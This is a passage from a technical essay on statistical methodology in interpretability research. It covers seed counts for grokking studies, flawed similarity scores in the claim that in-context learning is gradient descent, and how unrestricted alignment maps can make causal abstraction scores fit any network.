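| ((a + b)·(c + d)) mod 10 | 0 of 3 grokked | 3 of 10 grokked |

Neither change is surprising. If the true success rate is 30%, all three runs fail about a third of the time. Someone who read only the pilot might have concluded that the network cannot learn the second task from that much data.

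Changing the weight decay did produce differences well above the noise. On (a + b) mod 10, the rate was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The paper reports ten seeds for each rate, but ten seeds cannot give 27%. That figure probably comes from the thread experiment, which used the same task and weight decay and had a rate of 81 in 300 runs. The rise to 90% and the fall to zero are too large for this discrepancy to explain, but the difference between 20% and 27% is not evidence of an effect.

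### The missing circle

Ootani also looked for signs of a method in which the embeddings place the numbers on circles, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a larger transformer. This part of the study used 42 networks for each of the moduli 7 and 10.

The digit embeddings did not form the expected circle, and how strongly they concentrated on a few frequencies had almost no relation to whether the network generalised.

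A second measure did track generalisation. Ootani took the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs and measured how strongly a single frequency dominated the pattern. This measure's correlation with held-out accuracy was 0.37 for modulus 7 and 0.65 for modulus 10. Ootani calls this result partly definitional because the rule is periodic, so a network that answers correctly will almost automatically have periodic outputs, whatever algorithm it uses.

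The comparison is also less precise than an even split of 42 networks would allow, because 39 networks grokked for modulus 7 and only three did not. The difference between the two groups' averages is about as precise as one from 11 networks split evenly.

The network could still calculate with waves elsewhere, even though the circle is missing. All of Ootani's runs began with the same pretrained digit embeddings, so networks of this size might form a circle from a different starting network. Running more seeds from the same one couldn't show whether they would.

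### One seed for each of 384 settings

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), by contrast, trained small networks on modular addition and division using one seed for each of 384 combinations of task, width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. It then fitted a formula for when networks grok. Doubling the share of problems used for training, for example, made networks grok in about a quarter of the time.

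To check whether one seed was enough, Kataria reran ten of the settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean. This variation is far smaller than the differences between settings, where the delay between memorising and generalising ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. It is therefore reasonable to run more settings rather than more seeds when estimating an average trend over hundreds of settings.

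The same design provides little evidence about any one setting. Kataria's text gives the largest variation as 18%, near the boundary where networks stop grokking, but the accompanying table lists a setting with 68% variation, where only four of five runs grokked. That setting grokked quickly on average and had the strongest weight decay in the study, so failure was not an obvious risk. A single run there would probably have grokked, with no sign that another could fail.

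### How many runs for which claim

Suppose that a researcher trains n networks and finds the same mechanism in all of them. If the mechanism really occurs in a fraction f of runs, the probability of this result is fⁿ. Any f for which that probability is below 5% is hard to believe, which leaves a lower bound of:

f ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Conversely, if a variant occurs in a fraction q of runs, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ.

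| Runs, all showing the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency | Chance of missing a variant that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 30 | 90% | 4% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |

If a variant occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that none of ten seeds will produce it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 seeds, or 299 if the variant occurs in only 1% of runs.

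The wording of the claim then determines the number:

| Claim about one training recipe | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A network can learn this algorithm | 1 run, examined thoroughly |
| More than half of networks learn it | 5 of 5 runs, or 7 of 8 |
| At least 90% learn it | 29 of 29 runs, or 45 of 46 |
| At least 95% learn it | 59 of 59 runs |
| All networks learn it | no number of runs is enough |
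| The share that learn it, to within 10 points | about 100 runs |

If five training runs all produce networks that use the same algorithm, a researcher can barely support the claim that networks usually learn it. No number of agreeing runs can prove that networks always learn it, since a single exception would refute that claim.

In a typical example, Sager and colleagues conclude that every training rule they studied that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, mostly from three seeds per rule. For any one rule, three agreeing seeds give a 95% lower confidence bound of 37% on the share of runs that learn the algorithm. Agreement across rules adds support if we also assume that the rules behave alike. Their other main result, that the training rule affects how many neurons take part in the algorithm, needed fewer seeds because that number varied little between seeds.

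All these figures are valid only if rival algorithms do not also score high on the metric, and running more seeds cannot rule that out. The bounds also require that the researcher fixed the metric and its threshold before seeing the runs.

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) studied the effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, in transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Fourteen of their first 15 seeds grokked, and in those the rank fell most steeply an average of 964 steps after grokking. They then trained 15 more seeds with the measure already fixed. The steepest fall came after grokking in 14 of the new seeds and coincided with it in the other. This result gives a lower bound of 72% on the share of seeds in which the steepest fall comes after grokking. The first 15 seeds do not count towards that figure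 because the researchers had used them to define the measure.

### What counts as a run

Measurements from a single trained network are not independent observations of what training produces, even if there are 128 neurons and 12,769 possible inputs to average over. All the neurons and attention heads come from the same initial weights and the same training run, and every input passes through the same network. If that run happened to learn an unusual algorithm, every measurement would reflect it.

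If 90% of all neurons across ten 100-neuron networks fit a predicted pattern, each network might have 90 such neurons, or all the neurons in nine networks might fit while none in the tenth do. Only the second case contains a network with a different algorithm, but the combined percentage is the same in both. Researchers should therefore calculate a result for each network before comparing the networks.

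Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula for the cost of dependence. If k measurements each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is:

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as k grows. The k measurements are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. For example, 128 neurons are equivalent to about two independent observations if the correlation is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1.

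The same arithmetic applies to training runs that have too much in common. Bouthillier and colleagues tested five standard machine-learning tasks and found that the choice of training data usually caused more variation in performance than the initial weights. When they varied only the initial weights, as many researchers do, even 100 runs gave an estimate of average performance no better than one from about two fully independent repetitions. They recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the data split and the search for good training settings. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to generalise beyond Ootani's starting network would need several starting networks.

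A reported number of seeds may refer to repeats of the analysis rather than separate training runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of an image classifier that matter for a given class, and reports that the results overlapped by 97% on average across 40 seeds. Those seeds changed the random deletions made during the analysis. The overlap shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the network was not retrained for each seed.

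Repeatability within a network is still worth checking. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the inputs or analysis settings could produce very different circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the effects of drawing new examples, rewording prompts and moving from one example to the next. None of these changes involves retraining the network. If a claim is about one particular network, such as a released language model, its inputs are the right thing to sample. Researchers can test broader claims on existing suites of language models trained with several seeds.

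### Comparing settings on the same seeds

Two groups of training runs can differ by chance alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one program, with identical settings, on a simulated running robot. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to make such a split, and some will produce groups that look very different. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) similarly obtained a p-value of 0.031 when they compared two programs with the same true performance, using five seeds for each.

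Pairing removes part of this noise. The researcher runs each seed under both settings and compares the two results, so an easy set of training problems helps both settings equally. In Ootani's thread experiment, only the 49 flipped seeds carry information about which setting is better. If thread count did not affect the overall rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would then occur 39% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think the rate changed.

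The gain from pairing seeds depends on how strongly the seed influences both results. With 300 paired seeds, the standard error of the difference between thread counts was 2.3 percentage points. Without pairing, Ootani would have needed about 700 seeds for each thread count to reach the same precision. In the device comparison, where the seed mattered less, 130 unpaired seeds for each device would have been as precise as 100 paired ones.

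Two networks trained with the same seed number may not form a meaningful pair. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that one seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes. The networks can still share their training examples and data order, but a researcher has to check what the seed holds constant.

Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend measuring how often one setting beats the other across pairs of runs, instead of comparing only the averages. They suggest calling a difference meaningful if the better setting wins in at least 75% of pairs.

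### Runs that fail to learn

A researcher who studies an algorithm wants networks that have learned the task. If she trains 20 networks, discards the 15 that failed and finds the mechanism in the other five, she can claim that it occurs in more than half of successful networks, but not in more than half of all networks, because the 15 she discarded may lack it. She should report both how many networks she trained and how many learned the task.

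Leaving out failures can even reverse a conclusion. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether forcing a transformer's embedding matrix to have a low rank would make grokking come sooner:

| Limit on the embedding's rank | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit (128) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | none |
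| 8 | 0 of 5 | none |

A limit of 32 prevented grokking in four of five runs, as the second-to-last column shows. A limit of 32 or 24 seems to speed up grokking in the last column, but that average covers only the networks that grokked within 25,000 steps, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers and found that, at many sizes, the results formed two clusters, networks that succeeded and networks that failed. An average over both clusters can give a level of performance that hardly any network has. It also doesn't distinguish between more runs succeeding and successful runs getting better. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the success rate and the average among successful runs separately.

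The grokking rate also depends on which runs count as failures. Kataria reports that 297 of 356 completed runs grokked, or 83%. Including another 28 runs that broke down numerically before completion lowers the rate to 77%. The main formula for grokking time uses only the 297 successes. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which includes the 59 unsuccessful runs as cases where grokking had not happened by the end of training. It found trends in the same directions as the main formula, which makes it less likely that dropping the failures created them.

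Failed runs are also useful as control networks, because they share the architecture and much of the training but lack the ability under study. Mehendale and Chopra used seven transformers that memorised their training examples but never grokked, one from their main set and six trained with weaker weight decay. They tested a score for how closely each embedding dimension follows a single wave, which earlier researchers had seen rise during grokking. The score rose before grokking in nearly every successful run, which alone would have suggested that it gives early warning of grokking, but it also rose in all seven failed runs.

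## In-context learning as gradient descent: the untrained network as a control

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains several film reviews labeled positive or negative, followed by an unlabeled one, the model will usually supply the missing label. Its weights don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples must be in its activations.

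One explanation of in-context learning is that the model carries out gradient descent as it reads. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network, and each step shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers have made this claim about small transformers trained to fit straight lines and about pretrained language models. The evidence is much stronger for the small transformers. For language models it came mainly from similarity scores, and on one of those scores untrained networks did as well as a trained one.

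### One attention layer and one step

Suppose that a prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs (x_i, y_i), followed by a new input x. To predict its output with a linear rule y = w · x, start from w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error with learning rate η. The prediction is then:

w · x = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

An attention head can compute the same sum if it omits the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. The head compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by those comparisons. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.4/2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The attention head computes 0.4/2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), also 6.

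This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) tests whether training finds them, using single attention layers without softmax trained on random linear tasks with five seeds. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, their weights also matched the hand-constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, a single gradient step at the old learning rate overshot, and the trained layers got worse in the same way.

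Agreement in both weights and errors is strong evidence that the network learned gradient descent, although such a small network could have learned few other algorithms. Arvind Mahankali and colleagues later proved that one step of gradient descent is an optimal solution for a single layer of this kind.

The gradient descent account fits deeper networks less well. These networks generally outperformed the same number of gradient descent steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Matching five-layer networks required tuning ten additional parameters, and averaging the weights now raised the error. The researchers expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning in general.

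### The claim about language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the broader claim that pretrained language models learn from prompts by "implicit finetuning". Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on examples of a task. Their argument also begins by removing the softmax. The output of an attention head for a query q is then:

(W₀ + Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

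The matrix W₀ comes from the part of the prompt without the examples. For each example token i, the head computes two vectors, a value v_i and a key k_i. The sum of the outer products v_i k_iᵀ has the same form as the change that gradient descent makes to a weight matrix, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

The equation holds for every attention head without softmax, including one with random weights. It does not require the values to be the gradient of an error on the task. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a related result. The effect of a prompt on a transformer block equals the effect of a small change to the block's weights, although the network never computes that change. Adding tokens one by one produces a sequence of these changes with the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes has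 this form for a suitably chosen loss, and that their result holds for any weights, even at initialisation.

An identity that is true of every network cannot show what one network has learned, so Dai and colleagues' case depends on their experiments. They used two published GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification tasks:

- SST2, SST5 and MR ask for the sentiment of a sentence or review.
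- Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.
- AGNews asks for the topic of a news story.
- CB asks whether one statement follows from another.

They ran each model in three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained no examples. In the in-context condition, it contained up to 32. In the fine-tuning condition, they trained the model on the same examples in the same order, with one training step per example, and updated only the weights that produce keys and values.

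*SimAOU*, the similarity of attention output updates, compares the changes that the two kinds of learning make. Let h be the output of an attention layer at the last token, scaled to length 1. The score is the cosine similarity between two differences, averaged over layers and test examples:

SimAOU = sim(h_in-context − h_zero-shot, h_fine-tuned − h_zero-shot)

*SimAM*, the similarity of attention maps, compares how strongly the last token attends to the other tokens of the question. If m is the list of these attention weights before the softmax, the score is:

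SimAM = sim(m_in-context, m_fine-tuned)

The baseline for SimAM replaces m_fine-tuned with m_zero-shot. For SimAOU, Dai and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning update with a random one.

| Average over six tasks | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| SimAOU with fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| SimAOU with a random update | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| SimAM with the fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| SimAM with the zero-shot model | 0.338 | 0.355 |

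In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so almost any systematic similarity would have exceeded the random update's.

Dai and colleagues also looked at the test examples that fine-tuning got right and the zero-shot model got wrong. In-context learning got 86% of these right on the smaller model. But on SST2, for example, it got 92% of them right and 93% of all test examples right, so its overall accuracy may explain the overlap with fine-tuning. The two methods also differed in accuracy. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model's accuracy was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt.

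### How a shared component raises a cosine

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found faults in both scores. SimAM is flawed because it compares complete attention maps. Both maps come from the same model reading the same question, so they can share a large component before either kind of learning has any effect.

Suppose that the zero-shot weights are (6, 0), that examples in the prompt change them to (6, 2), and that fine-tuning changes them to (6, −2). The two results look alike:

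(6 × 6 − 2 × 2) / (√40 × √40) = 32/40 = 0.8

Subtracting the zero-shot weights leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), whose cosine similarity is −1. The two methods made exactly opposite changes, even though the cosine similarity before the subtraction was 0.8.

Deutch and colleagues therefore defined a corrected score, SimAM_Δ, which subtracts the zero-shot map first:

SimAM_Δ = sim(m_in-context − m_zero-shot, m_fine-tuned − m_zero-shot)

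The original SimAM also depends on the size of the changes, and therefore on the fine-tuning learning rate. A larger step in the right direction can lower the score because it moves the result away from the shared component.

SimAOU already subtracts the zero-shot output, but Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting, so the shared part does not cancel. Take a zero-shot output of (1, 0, 0) and two unrelated changes:

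| | In-context | Fine-tuned | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (1, 1.73, 0) | (1, 0, 1.73) | 0.25 |
| Change, without scaling | (0, 1.73, 0) | (0, 0, 1.73) | 0 |
| Output scaled to length 1 | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.87) | 0.25 |
| Change after scaling | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0.87) | 0.25 |

Scaling shrinks the zero-shot part of both outputs from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting the full zero-shot vector then leaves −0.5 in both, and that shared remainder produces the similarity of 0.25. Deutch and colleagues derive this value for random changes √3 times as long as the zero-shot output. More generally, if two perpendicular changes are t times as long as the zero-shot output and perpendicular to it, their score is:

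(1 − 1/√(1 + t²)) / 2

This is close to zero for small changes, about 0.15 when t is 1, and approaches 0.5 for very large ones. Dai and colleagues' averages of 0.186 and 0.225 are in the range that large enough unrelated changes could produce.

When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-weight model, scaling did raise the average SimAOU, from 0.102 to 0.187. For attention maps, the average was 0.435 on SimAM and 0.267 on SimAM_Δ.

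### The scores of untrained networks

Even the corrected scores were above zero, so they still had to be compared with scores from a control network. Deutch and colleagues used the same prompts and fine-tuning on an untrained model with the same architecture. Models acquire in-context learning through pretraining, so any similarity found in the untrained model cannot come from a learned form of gradient descent.

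| Task | SimAOU, trained | SimAOU, untrained | SimAM_Δ, trained | SimAM_Δ, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.220 | 0.150 |

The untrained model averaged very slightly higher than the trained model on the version of SimAOU without scaling. A second control, which kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers but was otherwise untrained, averaged 0.124.

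The SimAM_Δ result weakens the original claim less. The trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks, although only the difference on SST5 was large compared with the variation between seeds. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is therefore too strong for this score.

The control has other gaps. It omits AGNews, the task on which the trained model scored highest (0.18 on SimAOU and 0.50 on SimAM_Δ). The results are averaged over three seeds, but there was only one trained model, so the seeds are not separate pretraining runs. Four of the original six tasks also involve similar judgements about short opinions or descriptions.

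The experiment does not explain why untrained models score above zero on SimAOU even without scaling. Both updates start from the same weights and depend on the same examples, which might be enough to move the outputs in related directions. A researcher who compared the trained model only with random vectors would have attributed this similarity to learning.

### What the control refutes

The untrained networks scored as high on SimAOU as the trained model, so the trained model's score is not evidence of implicit fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't rule out implicit fine-tuning either, because a model could carry out gradient descent and score 0.086 while an untrained one scores 0.088 for unrelated reasons.

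The scores also test only the version of the claim in which every layer changes as if someone had fine-tuned the model itself. In the small regression networks, gradient descent fits a separate linear rule with a handful of weights, and its gradient has a simple formula. A language model might do something similar with its internal representations in a few layers. Deutch and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out this weaker correspondence.

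To argue that in-context learning is not gradient descent, a researcher needs a prediction that gradient descent gets wrong. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) used a prediction about the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. In-context learning does depend on their order, as they confirmed by giving LLaMa-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, eight AGNews examples in ten different orders.

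This rules out gradient descent on all the examples at once, but not the version that Dai and colleagues tested. As Deutch and colleagues point out, that version fine-tunes on one example after another, so it does depend on their order. Shen and colleagues made a more relevant comparison when they also measured two optimisers that process examples in sequence, and found that the optimisers' sensitivity to order differed from that of in-context learning.

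Another of their objections, that LLaMa's key and query matrices are not sparse enough, is weaker. At LLaMa's size, the hand-built attention layer for regression has key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's own are much less sparse. But the construction depends only on the product of the two matrices. Rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged and can fill in about half of each matrix, so the calculation does not require nearly so many zeros.

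Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. This was reasonable, and more cautious than many of their results might have suggested.

### A version that works layer by layer

Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to doubt that any forward pass could imitate ordinary fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the output of its fifth layer can depend only on the first five layers, a restriction they call *layer causality*. But fine-tuning changes the fifth layer based partly on error signals sent back from all the later layers.

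They designed a variant of gradient descent that respects it:

1. Take the output of one layer and convert it directly into a prediction of the next token, using the model's own final step.
2. Calculate the error of that prediction.
3. Update the layer to reduce the error, without sending any signal to other layers.
4. Do the same for every layer, then move on to the next token.

| Average over six tasks | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal version |
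|---|---|---|
| SimAOU, scaled | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| SimAOU, without scaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| SimAM | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| SimAM_Δ | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-causal version was more similar to in-context learning on both corrected scores, except on AGNews. It also scored higher than the untrained models on SimAM_Δ for every task in that comparison. However, the untrained models' scores came from ordinary gradient descent. A matched control would also apply the layer-causal procedure to an untrained model, since that procedure may raise the score regardless of what the model has learned.

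Deutch and colleagues suspected such side effects themselves. They had used the same learning rates for both methods, although the layer-causal version makes much larger updates. Its updates also differed substantially from ordinary ones, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most tasks. They describe the results as mildly encouraging and the scores as still low.

### The second-order rival

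For small transformers, the main challenge to the gradient descent explanation was that they might learn a second-order method instead. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed that transformers with many layers learn a second-order method.

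Write X for the matrix of inputs, y for the outputs and S for XᵀX. When S has an inverse, the weights with the smallest squared error are S⁻¹Xᵀy. The method that Fu and colleagues compared with the transformer, Iterative Newton, approximates the inverse by a matrix M and improves it repeatedly:

M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

When S is a single number, it is easy to see how fast this works. If the product S × M_k misses 1 by an error e, the next product misses it by e². Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by the same factor at every step. If that factor is one half:

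| Newton iterations | Remaining error | Gradient descent steps for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.000015 | 16 |

Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach the same error. Both methods eventually reach the same answer, so we have to measure their errors before they converge to tell them apart.

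Fu and colleagues did this with a 12-layer transformer that received up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They trained a separate readout for each layer to see how well its activations could predict the answer. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction by roughly as much as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers improved the prediction as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

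The experiment also used inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves very slowly along the shallowest. If the curvature differs by a factor of 100 between the two, the error in the shallowest direction might shrink by only 1% per step, and reducing it to 1% of its original size would take 459 steps. Newton's method, which squares the error at each iteration, would bring an initial error of 0.99 below 0.01 in nine iterations. The trained transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

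A similarity score for the final predictions was far less informative. The transformer's errors had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's method and 0.957 with those of gradient descent. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.920 with Newton's method and 0.916 with gradient descent. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, so a network can score above 0.9 without using either algorithm.

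The evidence favours a second-order method over plain gradient descent, but it does not show that the method is Newton's. Another method, BFGS, also improved in step with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. A 12-layer network built that way could carry out only four iterations, but the trained network matched 21, so it must work differently from their construction.

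The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is also fairly narrow. Their deeper networks had already beaten plain gradient descent, and GD++ corrects for curvature. Max Vladymyrov and colleagues found in 2024 that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge as quickly. Whether the deep networks perform gradient descent therefore depends partly on which variants the term includes, but plain gradient descent with a fixed step size describes them poorly.

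### Where the claim stands

Later experiments raise doubts about both accounts. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on regression problems whose outputs had a different distribution from those in training. The transformer generalised much worse than gradient descent, which suggests that it was not running a standard numerical algorithm. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found similarly sharp failures in transformers fitting polynomials and traced them to the network's final normalisation and to attention concentrating on a few examples.

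A single step of gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also fails on unfamiliar inputs, so a network's failure there does not rule out gradient descent. A test has to compare the network's errors with those the proposed algorithm would make on the same inputs.

Small changes in the set-up may also lead to different algorithms. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small transformers that, when trained with a penalty on large weights, mainly calculate the least-squares answer directly with the help of a normalisation layer. Another mechanism produced part of the fit, so one network may combine several methods.

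In-context learning in language models resembles other algorithms besides gradient descent. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that it behaves similarly both to classifiers trained by gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by looking up the most similar examples. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trained language models so that gradient updates would have the same effect as putting information in the prompt, but the updates only partly closed the gap with prompting.

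Other researchers attribute in-context learning to particular attention heads. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and function-vector heads compress the examples into a vector representing the task. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger language models depend mainly on function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples.

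In a newer version of the optimisation account, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine these in the same way as policy gradient, a method for training on rewards, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. They also measure how well the match holds in practice. Some of that agreement could again come from the architecture, and giving an untrained transformer the same prompts would help test this.

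## Causal alignment scores: when the search can fit any network

Scores such as SimAOU compare the outcomes of two processes, so a high value doesn't show that a network uses any particular step of an algorithm. Causal abstraction tests the steps themselves. A researcher writes down an algorithm with its intermediate variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. She then changes one of those parts and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

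The weak point of this test is the matching, which an automated search usually chooses to maximize the score. If the search is flexible enough, it can find a nearly perfect match in a network that cannot do the task.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Consider a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two items match and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise, the answer is "no". One algorithm for this task has two steps:

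1. Find out whether the first two items match (call this value *left*) and whether the last two match (*right*).
2. Answer "yes" if left and right are the same, and "no" if they differ.

To test whether a network computes left, the researcher runs it on a source input and records the activations that she has matched to left. She then runs it on a base input, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones and lets the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. The algorithm's prediction comes from making the same swap between its own variables:

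| | Items | Left | Right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | A A B C | match | no match | no |
| Source input | D E F F | no match | match | no |
| Base input with the source's left value | | no match | no match | yes |

The correct answer to both original inputs is "no", but the predicted answer after the swap is "yes", so the network cannot match this prediction by repeating its answer to either input.

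Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = number of swaps where the two answers agree / total number of swaps

If the answers agree after 870 of 1,000 swaps, IIA is 87%.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a probe can read `left` from activations that the later layers don't use. Swapping those activations doesn't change the network's answer, so IIA is no higher than it would be for a useless match.

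That level is often well above zero. Suppose each pair of items matches in half of the inputs, so swapping left should change the answer half the time. Swapping a part with no effect leaves an accurate network's answer unchanged. This agrees with the prediction in the other half of cases, so IIA is 50%. If only 10% of the swaps should change the answer, the same part scores 90%.

Researchers often treat a high score as proof that the network implements the hypothesized algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, states that "high IIA [interchange intervention accuracy] means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented".

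### The search for a match

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can miss it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to deal with this. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method has four steps:

1. Rotate the activations for the base and the source, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons.
2. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
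3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often.

Training changes only the rotation, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles.

The function that converts activations into new coordinates is called an alignment map. It must be invertible, because step 3 converts the coordinates back. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be a rotation, and a more complicated map could find variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

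### A theorem about unlimited maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
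- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Only the last assumption requires the network to have learned anything. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can usually produce all their possible outputs.

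The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that, under a loose enough mapping, physical systems implement programs so easily that saying they do means little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many philosophers expected that causal and counterfactual requirements would block such arguments. Causal abstraction includes such requirements, but the theorem shows that they are not enough when the map is unrestricted.

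### How the map supplies the algorithm

The proof constructs a suitable map. In a simplified version, the map turns a layer's activations into three coordinates, one for left, one for right and one spare. Every input has a number. The base input A A B C is number 17, and the source input D E F F is number 52.

1. The map writes the input's number in every coordinate. The base becomes (17, 17, 17), and the source becomes (52, 52, 52).
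2. The researcher swaps the left coordinate, which gives (52, 17, 17).
3. The inverse map must convert this back into activations. No input produces these coordinates naturally, so the inverse map is free to return any activations not already in use.
4. A table inside the inverse map lists left and right for every input. Left is "no match" for input 52, and right is "no match" for input 17, so the algorithm's answer is "yes".
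5. The inverse map returns activations from which the network will answer "yes".
6. The network answers "yes", and the swap counts as a success.

The map does all the comparing. The network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and have some activations that produce each answer, and a network with random weights can do both. If we fill the table with a rival algorithm's predictions, the rival also gets a perfect score.

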